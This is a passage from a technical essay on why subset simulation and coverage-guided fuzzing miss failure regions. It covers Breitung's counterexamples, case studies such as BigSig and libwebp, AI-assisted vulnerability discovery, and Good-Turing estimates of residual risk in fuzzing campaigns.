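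Breitung also objects to intervals built from $\delta$ because, in his 500 runs of a standard textbook example, the estimates were so skewed that a normal interval around them made little sense. Their logarithms were close to normal, so a fairly simple fix is to build the interval on the log scale. A region that drops out at an early level is harder to deal with, because it no longer affects $\delta$.

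### How a run loses the main failure region

Breitung's two-load frame shows how this happens. The table gives the levels that subset simulation would use if it estimated every cut-off exactly. The last column gives the share of each level's probability that lies on the $u_1$ side, where nearly all the real failures are.

| Level | Inputs it contains | Share on the $u_1$ side |
|---|---|---|
| $F_1$ | $u_1 > 1.65$ or $u_2 > 1.62$ | about half |
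| $F_2$ | $u_1 > 3.73$ or $u_2 > 2.33$ | 1% |
| $F_3$ | $u_1 > 3.81$ or $u_2 > 3.11$ | 7% |
| $F_4$ | $u_1 > 3.89$ or $u_2 > 3.89$ | half |
| Failure | $u_1 > 4$ or $u_2 > 5$ | 99% |

At first, $g$ falls ten times faster along $u_2$ than along $u_1$, so inputs with a large $u_2$ look much closer to failure. The slopes swap only after $u_2 = 2$ and $u_1 = 3.5$. At the second level, an input on the $u_1$ side has to be beyond 3.73 to be kept as a seed. With 500 inputs per level there are 50 seeds, and on average only 0.47 of them are on that side, so most runs have none. The chains in those runs start at large $u_2$ and ordinary values of $u_1$, and are very unlikely to reach the $u_1$ failures again.

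In *Branching Subset Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022) ran the method on this function 100 times with 500 inputs per level. In 77 of those runs, it never reached the neighbourhood of the main design point. The 100 estimates averaged 0.000024, fairly close to the true value of 0.000032, but hardly any single estimate was close to it.

A stuck run's estimate tends towards the probability of the $u_2$ failures alone, $\Phi(-5)$, or 0.00000029. If the 77 stuck runs averaged about that, the other 23 must have averaged about 0.0001, three times too high. They overestimate because even one seed on the $u_1$ side is 2% of the 50, twice the share that side should have at that level, and its chain can supply several more. As in the steered query tests, a few high estimates offset many low ones in the average.

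The stuck runs also underestimate the failure probability without showing any sign of it. In a typical one, the true probability is 110 times the estimate, but the run passes through six levels and ends with about 144 failures among 500 inputs, which looks like an adequate sample. If chain correlation is moderate (say $\gamma = 3$), the usual formula gives a relative error of about 60%, and even the upper bound, for fully correlated factors, is about 160%.

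*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) repeated the experiment 10,000 times with slightly different settings. At 500 inputs per level, the mean estimate was 0.0000323, almost exactly right, but the relative error across runs was 290%. A run used 4,527 evaluations on average. Plain Monte Carlo with the same number of evaluations would have a relative error of about 263%, so subset simulation gained nothing on this function. Plain Monte Carlo would also be less misleading. About 87% of its runs would contain no failures, and the rule of three would then give an upper limit of 0.00066, which is about twenty times the true probability but does not understate the risk.

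### When a lost region does no harm

A run can lose several failure regions and still give a good estimate. Breitung tested a function with four equally probable failure regions, one in each corner of the plane. Of 50 runs, one found a single design point, 11 found two, 29 found three and nine found all four. He suspected that missing regions would cause systematic underestimation.

Kanjilal and Bect tested nearly the same function, with a true $p$ of 0.00000133, and found no such underestimation. At 500 inputs per level, the mean estimate was 0.00000152, slightly too high. The product formula can account for all four corners even when only one still has samples. The early factors, estimated while all four corners have samples, include the probability of all four. Later factors are ratios, such as the share of $F_3$ that also lies in $F_4$, and by symmetry these ratios are the same in every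 corner, so they can be estimated from one.

So the number of regions a run misses is a poor guide to its error. On the two-load frame, failure makes up a third of the probability on the $u_1$ side of $F_2$, but only about 1 part in 35,000 on the $u_2$ side. A run that keeps only $u_2$ seeds wrongly applies the $u_2$ ratio to the $u_1$ side as well. In the symmetric case, even if the probability is right, a run that misses a region gives an engineer an incomplete list of the ways the structure can fail.

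### The same failures described by a different function

The failure probability depends only on which inputs fail. Subset simulation also depends on the values of $g$ for inputs that don't fail, because it ranks them. Breitung illustrates this with a system that fails when $u_1$ is above 5 or $u_2$ is below −4. Its $p$ is about 0.000032, nearly all of it from $u_2$. With $g = \min(5-u_1,\; 4+u_2)$, the method gets this right. He then replaces $4+u_2$ by an S-shaped function with the same sign everywhere:

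$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2(u_2+4)}} - 0.5$$

No input changes from safe to failing or back, but Breitung reports that the samples now move towards $u_1 = 5$ and the estimate drops to 0.00000029.

The formula as printed shouldn't produce this effect. The S-shaped part never exceeds 0.5, while $5-u_1$ is around 5 for ordinary inputs, so the smaller of the two depends on $u_2$ alone and the levels move toward the correct design point. Multiplying the S-shaped part by 100, which again changes no signs, does produce it. The scaled part stays above 5 until $u_2$ is below about −3.9, so the levels follow $u_1$ and most runs end up near the wrong answer.

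The panel example shows the same thing without an S-curve. The panel fails at 4 and at −3 whether or not its clips give warning. Subset simulation moves toward the suction failures in almost every run if the clips give warning, but a quarter of runs with 1,000 inputs per level miss those failures if they don't. FORM's distance $\beta$ is the same in both cases, although the optimiser that searches for it also follows the slopes of $g$ and can go wrong in the same way.

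### Replies to the counterexamples

Some supporters of subset simulation had already raised the possibility that it could fail. Au and Wang's 2014 textbook on the method includes a case in which the samples have difficulty reaching the failure region, and suggests checking the curve of estimated probabilities for sharp bends. Breitung replies that in his examples the samples move in the wrong direction, which generally can't be seen in such a curve.

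In an earlier exchange over a different criticism, *Discussion of Paper by F. Miao and M. Ghosn* (2012) responds to a proposed modification meant to fix, among other things, the "burn-in" problem, the need to run a Markov chain for a while before its output counts. The standard defence is that the seeds already follow the right distribution, so the chains need no warm-up. But this is true only on average over many runs, and it doesn't help a run that has no seed on the $u_1$ side.

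OpenTURNS accepts the counterexamples and advises analysts to use what they know about the system's physics. Breitung goes further, saying engineers should use subset simulation only when another method can confirm the result. In *SORM, Design Points, Subset Simulation, and Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2021), he calls it "a disguised importance sampling method" and argues for returning to design points and using sampling as a supplement.

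He is right that the user of a black box can't tell when more samples are needed, even though more samples would eventually fix all his examples. But design points are a weaker alternative than he suggests. On his two-load frame, a FORM search from the wrong start gives the same wrong answer as a stuck subset simulation run, and random restarts can't prove that the list of design points is complete. FORM's advantage is that restarting it takes little computation.

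### What the modified methods gain

Most later work tries to repair subset simulation by protecting seeds that look unpromising. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching version tests pairs of inputs by evaluating $g$ halfway between them. On the two-load frame, an input at $u_1 = 2$, $u_2 = 0$ has $g = 0.65$, and one at $u_1 = 0$, $u_2 = 1.8$ has $g = 0.5$. Their midpoint has $g = 0.75$, further from failure than either, which suggests that the two inputs belong to different failure regions. The algorithm groups inputs by such tests, divides the space between the groups, and runs subset simulation separately in each part, so inputs on the $u_1$ side are ranked only against each other.

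In Kinnear and DiazDelaO's tests on this function, branching had a lower error than the plain method at every setting they tried, for the same number of evaluations. The advantage was smaller, but still present, when they added 48 inputs that had no effect on the outcome. Branching uses some of its evaluations on midpoints, and a part of the space with too few seeds may get no chains.

Branching also needs samples on both sides before it can separate them. In a harder test function, also from Breitung, a barrier of safer inputs lies between the origin and the main design point, so almost no random start leads to that point. For such cases, Kinnear and DiazDelaO propose niching importance sampling. It runs one chain at a time, keeps later chains out of areas that earlier ones have explored, and adds noise to start some chains further out. It then uses the failures it finds as starting points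 for a mixture proposal. They report that it consistently avoided the stuck runs of existing methods on several test functions with more than one failure region. The search is still a heuristic, so it can't guarantee that it has found every region.

Kanjilal and Bect's directional version divides the space into bins, each a set of directions from the origin, and gives each bin its own cut-off at every level. The table shows their results on the two-load frame over 10,000 runs. Their logarithmic errors are converted here to factors, so 10 means a typical estimate is ten times too high or too low.

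| Method | Inputs per level | Average evaluations | Relative error across runs | Typical factor of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subset simulation | 500 | 4,527 | 290% | 78 |
| Directional, one failure region per bin | 500 | 4,816 | 133% | 3.2 |
| Directional, poorly placed bins | 500 | 5,093 | 296% | 76 |
| Subset simulation | 4,000 | 29,347 | 92% | 5.1 |
| Directional, one failure region per bin | 4,000 | 37,845 | 40% | 1.5 |
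| Directional, poorly placed bins | 4,000 | 39,787 | 96% | 5.6 |

With well-placed bins, the typical error at 500 inputs per level falls from a factor of 78 to about 3, with 6% more evaluations. The gain disappears entirely with the poorly placed bins, which split the plane into left and right halves and so leave the main failure region in the same bin as half of the smaller one. On the function with four equal regions, the directional version finds all four but estimates $p$ slightly less accurately than plain subset simulation, because it has to estimate a separate cut-off for each bin from the same number of inputs.

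Placing the bins well requires some idea of where the failures are. Using one bin for every combination of input signs would avoid this requirement, but ten inputs already require 1,024 bins. Kanjilal and Bect suggest starting with an ordinary run, looking for clusters in its samples and splitting the space accordingly. This could work on the two-load frame, where half of the first level still lies on the $u_1$ side. On the panel with silent clips, it could not help runs that start without a suction failure.

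## Why bugs survive years of fuzzing

Fuzzers work a little like subset simulation. They keep promising inputs, change them at random and run the program again. In subset simulation, an input is promising when its $g$ is low, but most programs have no $g$ that measures the distance to a crash. A coverage-guided fuzzer instead keeps any input that makes the program execute code no earlier input reached. Fuzzers find thousands of bugs this way, but they can also run for years on a program with serious bugs and report nothing.

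### The fuzzing loop

The manual for a widely used fuzzer, LLVM's *libFuzzer*, describes the parts of the loop:

1. A programmer writes a harness, a short function that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the code under test.
2. The fuzzer starts from seed inputs, such as a few small image files for an image library.
3. It mutates a seed, for example by changing a byte or splicing two inputs together, and runs the harness on the result.
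4. If the run executes new code, the fuzzer saves the input for further mutation. Otherwise it discards it.
5. An oracle decides whether the run failed. Usually this means watching for crashes, with the help of sanitizers: extra checks, added by the compiler, that stop the program when it makes an error such as writing past the end of a buffer.

LLVM's example is a program that crashes if its input starts with "HI!" and checks the three characters one after another. A random three-byte input has a 1 in 17 million chance of matching. But an input that starts with H gets one check further than the others, so the fuzzer saves it and starts looking for the I. In the manual's sample log, the last numbered line before the crash is run 1,832. If the program compared all three characters in one step, an input with two of them right would execute the same code as an input with none. (libFuzzer can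 get round this in simple cases by also watching the values that a program compares.)

Google runs this loop continuously for open-source software through a free service called OSS-Fuzz. *Raise or Check?* (2026) counts 1,320 projects on it in August 2025. By default, the service rebuilds each project once a day. Google (2024) reports that it helped find and fix over 11,000 vulnerabilities in the eight years to late 2024.

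A project usually has a burst of bug reports when it joins a continuous fuzzing service. After that, bugs turn up at a constant rate, and about 77% of them come from recent code changes, according to earlier work by Zhu and Böhme summarised in *An Empirical Study of Fuzz Harness Degradation* (2025). The small share from older code doesn't establish that this code is nearly free of bugs. Code coverage, the share of the program's code that the tests execute, can be misleading in the same way. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (2025) cites evidence that fuzzers find more bugs as they execute more code, and that coverage grows roughly logarithmically over time. If so, going from four days of fuzzing to eight adds only as much new code as going from one day to two, and the curve soon looks flat. Statisticians can use such data to estimate how much the same fuzzer has still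 to find, but not what that fuzzer cannot reach.

### Code that no harness calls

GStreamer, a framework that plays media files on Linux desktops, had been on OSS-Fuzz for seven years when a researcher at GitHub Security Lab found 29 new vulnerabilities in it in December 2024. According to GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing*, GStreamer had only two active fuzzers, and they executed about 19% of its code. The fuzzing therefore provided no evidence about the other 81%. By comparison, the cryptography library OpenSSL had 139 fuzzers, and the compression library bzip2 had 93% code coverage.

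GitHub partly blames how people treat the service. Developers who aren't security experts may enrol a project, feel that Google is now protecting it, and stop paying attention. Some enrolled projects fail to build, so the service can't fuzz them.

A low coverage figure at least shows that code is going untested, but the figure leaves out any code missing from the build. Poppler, a library that reads PDF files, had 16 fuzzers and a respectable code coverage of about 60%. Evince, the Ubuntu document viewer that uses Poppler, also came with DjVuLibre, a library for an older document format. OSS-Fuzz did not include DjVuLibre in its build, so the 60% did not account for it. GitHub's researchers found a critical vulnerability in DjVuLibre that affected anyone who opened a malicious file. Even some libraries in the build gave the fuzzer no feedback, because they were compiled without the necessary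 instrumentation.

Bugs can also survive because programmers fuzz only half of a library. Exiv2 reads and writes the metadata in image files, such as the camera model. It joined OSS-Fuzz in 2021, and the fuzzing found several vulnerabilities, but other researchers were still reporting new ones in 2025. GitHub explains that people who fuzz media formats concentrate on decoding, because hostile files arrive there, and neglect encoding. But a server that converts images or makes thumbnails also runs the encoder.

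Google Project Zero (2024), the company's bug-hunting team, reported that an AI agent called Big Sleep had found a memory error in the database engine SQLite. A one-line query triggers it. The OSS-Fuzz harness could not have found the bug because its build lacked the SQLite extension that the query uses. A second harness contained a copy of the faulty function from before the bug was introduced.

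Google has also used language models to write the missing harnesses. By November 2024, the new harnesses had reached 370,000 more lines of code across 272 projects and found 26 vulnerabilities in projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. One was an OpenSSL bug, probably two decades old, that no existing harness could have reached. Another was in a cJSON function that already had a harness. Google notes that different settings can make the same function behave differently, so one harness per function may not be enough.

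Some of the bugs that AI models found in Firefox in 2026 were in failure regions that a fuzzer can't reach if it only mutates web pages. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one that appears only when a user picks a color in a dialog box, which ordinary automated tests can't do. Anthropic's model modified the color picker to imitate the user. For another bug, it intercepted the system's address lookups to simulate a malicious server.

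### Limits on size and time

Most harnesses also limit input length. Without seeds or other instructions, libFuzzer generates nothing longer than 4,096 bytes. GitHub gives the limit for AFL, another common fuzzer, as 1 MB, and mentions a bug in the library libxml2 that needs an input of more than 2 GB.

Time limits have the same effect. Fuzzers often allow only 1 to 10 milliseconds per run. One Poppler bug requires a 32-bit counter to wrap around to zero, which takes over four billion increments. A GitHub researcher's demonstration ran for 12 hours, about four million times a 10-millisecond limit.

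A fuzzing harness may reject inputs that the program accepts in real use. The harness for dav1d, a video decoder used in web browsers, rejected frames larger than 4,096 × 4,096 pixels, although the decoder itself has no default size limit on 64-bit computers. When several threads decode a large enough frame, a 32-bit number overflows and the decoder writes outside its memory. Galloway, a Google engineer, found this bug in late 2023 by removing the harness's limit and running the existing multithreaded fuzzer with a sanitizer that detects such overflows.

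OSS-Fuzz limited each fuzzer to 2.5 GB of memory so that Google could fit more fuzzers onto its machines. Short, fast runs probably find more bugs per dollar. Galloway suggests keeping them but occasionally running a fuzzer with much more memory. He also ran dav1d's fuzzer on ARM processors, which OSS-Fuzz did not cover, and found nothing.

### BigSig

In 2021, Ormandy, then at Project Zero, found a bug in Network Security Services (NSS), Mozilla's cryptography library. He named it BigSig and wrote a postmortem on why nobody had found it sooner (Ormandy, 2021).

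To verify a digital signature, NSS copied it into a 2,048-byte buffer, which is big enough for a signature from a 16,384-bit key, far larger than anyone needs. NSS checked that the signature was the right length for its key, but not that it fit in the buffer. A longer signature with a matching key therefore overwrote the memory after the buffer. NSS copied the signature before checking whether it was genuine, so a signature made of a few kilobytes of the letter A could cause the overflow.

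The faulty code in NSS dates from October 2003, and a reorganisation in June 2012 made it exploitable. In 2017, programmers repeated the mistake when they added another type of signature. Few libraries were tested more closely during those years. Mozilla ran its own fuzzers on NSS, Chrome's developers ran theirs until 2015, and NSS was one of the first projects on OSS-Fuzz. Coverity, a tool that looks for errors without running the program, had monitored it since at least 2008. The fuzzers had suitable seed inputs, and their sanitizer could easily detect this kind of overflow.

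Ormandy's first explanation is that Mozilla fuzzed each component separately. One fuzzer tested the decoder that turns the bytes of a certificate into objects such as public keys. The fuzzer threw these objects away immediately, so it may well have produced an oversized key, but it never used one to verify a signature.

He also criticises the fuzzers' 10,000-byte input limit, which NSS itself did not have. This probably mattered less for BigSig, because the key and the signature each have to be just over 2,048 bytes long, and a certificate containing both can stay under 5,000 bytes. The limit excluded most of the failure region, but not all of it. If the buffer had been 16,000 bytes, the fuzzers could not have triggered the same bug.

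The third problem was that OSS-Fuzz combined the coverage of all the NSS fuzzers into one figure. Some of them tested the protocol for secure web connections and ran the code for checking certificates, but always with the same certificates, hard-coded in the harness. Another fuzzer varied the certificates but never verified a signature. The combined figure made the verification code look well tested, although none of the fuzzers that ran it could have triggered the bug. Planting one oversized signature check as a test would have exposed the gap.

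Ormandy's own fuzzer recombined pieces of certificates and tracked which functions had called which. He doubts that the bug proves the value of these techniques, since he sees no reason a basic fuzzer couldn't have found it. He recommended using the decoded objects before discarding them, reporting code coverage separately for each fuzzer, and raising the size limit to 16,777,215 bytes, the size of the largest certificate a server can present. Mozilla's *Fuzzing NSS*, the current guide for the library's developers, tells them to set that limit on new harnesses.

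### Code that ran without failing

Separate coverage reports would have exposed BigSig's gap, but code coverage shows only that a line ran, not which values it ran with. GitHub gives the example of a web server function that divides by 4,312 minus the padding size in a client's request, so it fails only when the padding is exactly 4,312. The fuzzer executed the function 1,910 times without a crash.

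If the fuzzer chose the padding as a random 32-bit number, 1,910 runs would have about a one in two million chance of hitting 4,312, the value that crashes the server. Feedback doesn't improve the odds, because a padding of 4,311 executes the same code as a padding of 7. The rule of three would put the failure probability below about 0.16% if the runs were independent, but mutations of the same seeds are not. Even with independent runs, the bound would apply only to inputs like the fuzzer's, and not to those from a client who wants to crash the server and can send 4,312 every time.

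GitHub's remedy is to make the fuzzer treat new values of a variable like new code. Recording every value of a 32-bit number would create four billion cases, so the programmer groups the values into ranges and tracks only a few variables, which still requires guessing which ones matter. libFuzzer has a related option that tracks the values in comparisons, but LLVM warns that it can halve the fuzzer's speed and make the collection of saved inputs several times larger. It also wouldn't help here, since the function divides by the number without comparing it to anything.

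Most fuzzers record which steps from one block of code to the next have occurred, but not their order. If a program applies several plug-ins to the same data, two different orders can leave it in quite different states but produce the same record. Ormandy shows how this can lead a fuzzer to discard a useful input. Suppose one command fills a buffer with as many bytes as the user asks for, while a second calls the same code with a safe, fixed length. The second command executes all the code the first one does and a little more. When the fuzzer trims its collection to the inputs needed for full coverage, it can drop the first command, the only one that can fail. Subset simulation loses its best seeds in much the same way on Breitung's two-load frame. Fuzzers can avoid this by also recording the chain of function calls, but they then have many more cases to explore.

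In 2026, an AI model found a bug of this kind in FFmpeg, a heavily fuzzed video library. FFmpeg's H.264 decoder divides each frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each position in the frame belongs to. The value 65,535 marks a position that belongs to no slice. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a frame with 65,536 slices has one numbered 65,535. The decoder then mistakes an empty position for part of that slice and writes outside its memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003 and became a vulnerability in 2010.

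Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per frame. Automated tests had executed the faulty line five million times, according to an Anthropic figure reported by PiunikaWeb (2026). A fuzzer gets no sign of progress as the number of slices rises. libFuzzer roughly counts how often each piece of code runs, but the counters in its sample log are 8 bits wide and can't exceed 255. Size limits may also have contributed, since a file with that many slices is far longer than libFuzzer's default limit of 4,096 bytes. Mozilla describes a similar case in Firefox, where a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit field and fuzzers missed the bug for years.

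In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues reported a bug that an earlier Anthropic model had found in CGIF, a library for GIF images. CGIF assumed that compressed data is always shorter than the original. Some images break this assumption by filling up the compressor's table of symbols, which forces it to insert extra codes. According to the report, tests could execute every line and branch of CGIF without producing such an image. The same model found a bug in the smart-card tool OpenSC, on a line that fuzzers seldom executed because an input had to meet many conditions to reach it.

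A fuzzer can have the right harness and enough time and still have almost no chance of finding a bug. SRLabs' *Advanced fuzzing unmasks elusive vulnerabilities* tested why OSS-Fuzz had missed a serious bug in Google's image library libwebp, which attackers were already using when it was discovered. Two of the seven existing harnesses crashed when given the known bad file. But a fuzzer that started from normal images, with its feedback restricted to the relevant functions, found nothing in three days. The bug is triggered only if five tables in the file are together slightly too large for their buffer, because smaller tables do no harm and the decoder rejects files with larger ones.

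SRLabs estimates that the fuzzer would have to guess about 20 bytes correctly with no feedback. The chance of that is one in $256^{20}$, or about one in $10^{48}$, so even a billion runs a second would take more than $10^{31}$ years. The region counts as missed rather than excluded because the fuzzer could in theory reach it, but in practice it almost certainly would not. When SRLabs supplied a seed file that already contained two-thirds of the tables, the fuzzer found the bug in about 40 hours.

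Similarly, Project Zero ran AFL for 150 CPU-hours on the right version of SQLite, with seeds containing the necessary keywords, and did not find the one-line query that triggers the bug. AFL is poorly suited to database queries, because most mutations break their grammar and SQLite rejects them. Still, Project Zero concluded that code coverage was a poor guide to this bug, and that a fuzzer would find it quickly only from a seed very close to the failing query.

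### Failures the oracle does not notice

Sometimes a fuzzer triggers a bug but misses it because the program keeps running. Crashes and sanitizers mainly reveal memory errors. SRLabs gives Shellshock as an example of a bug type that fuzzers don't cover. This 2014 flaw made a common Unix shell run commands hidden in ordinary data, without crashing.

Carlini, Lucas and colleagues mostly limited their search to memory errors because these are easy to confirm. For some programs, that excludes most vulnerabilities. Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a data transfer tool installed on billions of devices, wrote late in 2026 that his team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities so far that year. In *Actual curl rewrites in rust*, he estimates that a memory-safe programming language would probably have prevented only 14 of them. A sanitizer would presumably have missed most of the other 67, even if a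 fuzzer had generated the inputs that trigger them.

A flaw reported in August 2026, for example, let a tab character bypass one of the security rules for cookies. An oracle can detect that failure only if it checks the rule. Programmers can add such checks as assertions, which stop the program when a condition is false. The SQLite build that Big Sleep tested had assertions switched on, and one caught the bad value immediately. A normal release would have kept running and corrupted its own memory, possibly without crashing straight away.

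### What later searches found

An AI model that can read the source code can get past several of these obstacles. For example, it can find a counter that is too small for its purpose and write an input that overflows it, without needing feedback along the way. In 2025 Mozilla typically fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in Firefox a month, from all sources. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Claude Mythos Preview found 271 of these, which Mozilla fixed in a single release. Only about 37 came from fuzzing and other older techniques. One of the bugs Mozilla describes was in WebAssembly code that its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed extensively.

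Anthropic also tests its models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz projects, making one attempt at each of about 7,000 entry points. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues report that two earlier models each produced around 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest grades, while Mythos Preview produced 595. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 (Anthropic, 2026).

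But a model can also miss bugs. When someone ran Mythos Preview on curl in May 2026, it reported five vulnerabilities. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, Stenberg (2026) writes that his team accepted one, of low severity, and that he saw no evidence that the model was much better than earlier tools. The scan found no memory errors, which fits curl's long history of fuzzing. More researchers then examined curl, and according to the security company AISLE, a later release fixed a record 18 vulnerabilities.

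On August 24 Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more in curl and that OpenAI's scanner also showed an empty list. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026) reports that within days AISLE's system had sent 29 reports, six of which curl's team confirmed as vulnerabilities. Fort works for AISLE, which sells the system, but curl's developers decided which reports to confirm. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that in November another Anthropic service flagged 45 possible vulnerabilities in curl, of which the team confirmed five. Some of these bugs may have been recently introduced, since curl's code changes every day. Similarly, The Next Web reported that after Google's and Anthropic's searches of FFmpeg, an agent from another company, Depthfirst, found 21 more bugs there, including one from 2003.

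Stenberg adds that the bugs AI tools report in curl tend to be ones no user has ever run into. If so, they contribute almost nothing to $p$ when the operating distribution is ordinary use. For a security bug, this understates the risk, because an attacker chooses the input.

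## Estimating undiscovered risk from what a fuzzer has seen

When a fuzzer has found nothing for weeks, someone has to decide whether to stop it. *Statistical Guarantees for Automated Software Testing* (2018) describes a certification scheme that doesn't specify how much fuzzing is enough or how much risk of a remaining vulnerability is acceptable, so the individual security researcher decides, mostly from experience. Since then, Marcel Böhme and several co-authors have tried to replace that judgement with a number computed from the fuzzer's records.

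### Testing as a survey of species

Ecologists who trap insects in a rainforest catch the common species many times and miss many of the rare ones, and they have developed statistical methods for estimating how much they missed. *STADS* (Software Testing as Discovery of Species; Böhme, 2018) treats fuzzing as the same kind of survey. Each test input corresponds to a trapped insect, and its species is whatever the tester records about the run, such as the path it took through the program or the memory error it caused. If the tester records which branches ran, one input can belong to many species.

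Most of the information about undiscovered species comes from the rare ones already caught. The next insect is unlikely to be a new species if a survey has caught every known species hundreds of times. But if it caught many species only once, it probably missed others about as rare. Böhme hypothesizes that we can similarly use the rare branches a fuzzer has run to learn about the branches it could run but hasn't yet.

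### Counting what turned up once

The estimate itself comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good's wartime work on the Enigma cipher, which The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* uses to introduce it. Suppose a fuzzer draws $n$ inputs independently from a fixed distribution, and each input runs branch $i$ with probability $p_i$. A branch that exactly one of the $n$ inputs has run is a singleton. Any of the $n$ inputs could be the one that runs it, and the other $n-1$ must all miss it, so the expected number of singletons $f_1$ is

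$$E[f_1] = \sum_i n\,p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{E[f_1]}{n} = \sum_i p_i\,(1-p_i)^{n-1}$$

Each term on the right is the probability that $n-1$ inputs miss branch $i$ and the next input runs it. The sum is therefore the number of new branches to expect from one more input, which fuzzing researchers call the coverage rate. (Strictly, it is the rate after $n-1$ inputs, but for large $n$ the difference is negligible.) Nobody knows the $p_i$, but anyone can count singletons, so the Good-Turing estimate is simply

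$$\frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{\text{branches seen exactly once}}{\text{number of tests}}$$

If a fuzzer has run 10 million inputs and 20 branches have turned up exactly once, the estimated chance that the next input reaches a new branch is $20/10^7 = 2\times10^{-6}$, or one new branch per 500,000 runs. At 1,000 runs a second, that is about one every eight minutes. If the 20 singletons came from 20 separate inputs, chance would typically move the count by four or five either way, so the relative error is about 22%.

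The discovery probability is the chance that the next input shows anything new. It can't exceed the coverage rate, because one input may run several new branches.

### From new code to new bugs

Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, define the residual risk of a campaign that has found no bugs as the probability that the next input triggers one. They connect it to the other two quantities:

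$$\text{residual risk} \;\le\; \text{discovery probability} \;\le\; \text{coverage rate}$$

If a bug counts as a species, every new bug is a discovery, but most discoveries are only new code. The chance that the next input exposes a bug would then be at most the estimated discovery probability, which is about 2 in a million with 20 singletons. Böhme calls such a limit a statistical correctness guarantee and imagines a client who asks for one of $10^{-8}$. Lee and Böhme describe the resulting stopping rule, which is to run the fuzzer until the estimated discovery probability falls below a threshold such as one in a million. With 20 singletons, that would take 20 million runs.

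The argument assumes that the inputs are independent, that their distribution stays fixed, and that every new failure shows up as a new species.

If the first two premises hold, the tester hardly needs the singletons. By the rule of three, ten million independent runs without a failure give a 95% upper limit of $3\times10^{-7}$, about seven times lower than the Good-Turing figure. The rule of three gives the lower number whenever there are more than three singletons. Good-Turing would be more useful where the rule of three doesn't apply, as with a fuzzer that changes its distribution as it learns, but the derivation above doesn't apply there either.

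### A fuzzer that changes its own odds

Coverage-guided fuzzers, also called greybox fuzzers, violate the first two premises by design. In the program that crashes on "HI!", a random input has a 1 in 17 million chance of causing the crash. Once the fuzzer has saved an input that starts with "HI", replacing one random byte raises the chance to about 1 in 770.

The probability that a greybox fuzzer finds a particular error rises during the campaign. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call this problem adaptive bias in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*. They find that estimators built for a fixed distribution "systematically and substantially" underestimate the risk. If an engineer stops when the estimate reaches an acceptable level, the campaign may need to be orders of magnitude longer before the true risk falls to that level.

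In the worked example, suppose the last of the 10 million runs produced a promising new seed. The fuzzer then mutates that seed in one run out of every hundred, and one in a hundred of those mutants reaches more new code. The discovery probability is now at least 1 in 10,000. If the seed ran one new branch, the number of singletons rises only from 20 to 21, so the estimate is still about 2 in a million, nearly 50 times too low. The extra singleton also soon disappears, because many mutants of the seed run the same branch again.

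Böhme's original evaluation was more encouraging. He ran the fuzzer AFL on six programs for a combined 8.2 months and found reasonably low bias, even though AFL uses feedback. But he called that study preliminary, and the 2021 analysis is better evidence here because it deals with adaptive bias directly.

Böhme and his 2021 co-authors also proposed corrections. The Reset estimator counts only the singletons seen since the fuzzer added its latest seed or latest few seeds. The Mean Local estimator keeps a separate record for each seed and averages the results, weighting each seed by how often the fuzzer picks it. Lee and Böhme tested both in 24-hour campaigns on eight programs, with 20 repetitions each. Reset's estimates were too low on all eight, typically by a factor of 100 to 200,000. Mean Local's were too high on all eight, by a factor of 13 to 740, partly because it assigns a high default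 value to seeds that the fuzzer hasn't mutated yet.

Lee and Böhme's own version of Mean Local typically overestimated by a factor of about two on SQLite, but by a factor of almost 700 on the data parser JsonCpp. Mean Local is still the safer choice, because a high estimate wastes computer time, while a low one can lead a tester to stop too early. Neither estimator is accurate enough to show that a campaign has met a particular threshold.

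### Bugs in code that has already run

Turning the feedback off restores the first two premises, but a bug may still be in code the fuzzer has already run. In the web server function that fails only when the padding is 4,312, a crash would count as a new species, but there is no singleton to indicate the risk before it happens. The faulty line in FFmpeg had run five million times, so it wasn't a singleton either.

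For a fuzzer with a fixed distribution, this error is limited. If bugs in familiar code had a combined probability well above $3/n$, at least one would almost certainly have appeared in $n$ runs. But if the fuzzer has seen every branch at least twice after 10 million runs, the Good-Turing estimate is zero, even though a bug with a probability of one in 10 million has a 37% chance of being missed in that many runs. Lee and Böhme avoid the zero by always counting at least one singleton, which here gives an estimate of one in 10 million.

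Even a correct estimate of the residual risk applies only to inputs the fuzzer generates, not to inputs from a client who sends 4,312 on purpose.

### Regions the fuzzer cannot reach

In an excluded region, every $p_i$ is zero, so the region adds nothing to the expected number of singletons, however often real users go there. For example, the query service fails on mixed alphabets, which make up 1 in 1,000 real queries, but the fuzzer's generator never mixes them. As the fuzzer reaches rare branches a second time, the number of singletons falls while $n$ grows. With one singleton left after 10 million runs, the estimate is one in 10 million. At a million queries a day, a reader might take that to mean at most one failure every ten days, but the service actually fails 1,000 times a day. If no new singletons appeared, the estimate after a billion runs would be at least a hundred times lower,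 while the service's failure rate would be unchanged.

Böhme limits his hypothesis to the fuzzer's search space, so this case doesn't contradict it. That space can be much smaller than the word "fuzzer" suggests. *Reachable Coverage* (Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) defines it by the testing tool, the harness and the seeds together. For example, none of the NSS fuzzers could trigger BigSig, so it was outside all of their search spaces.

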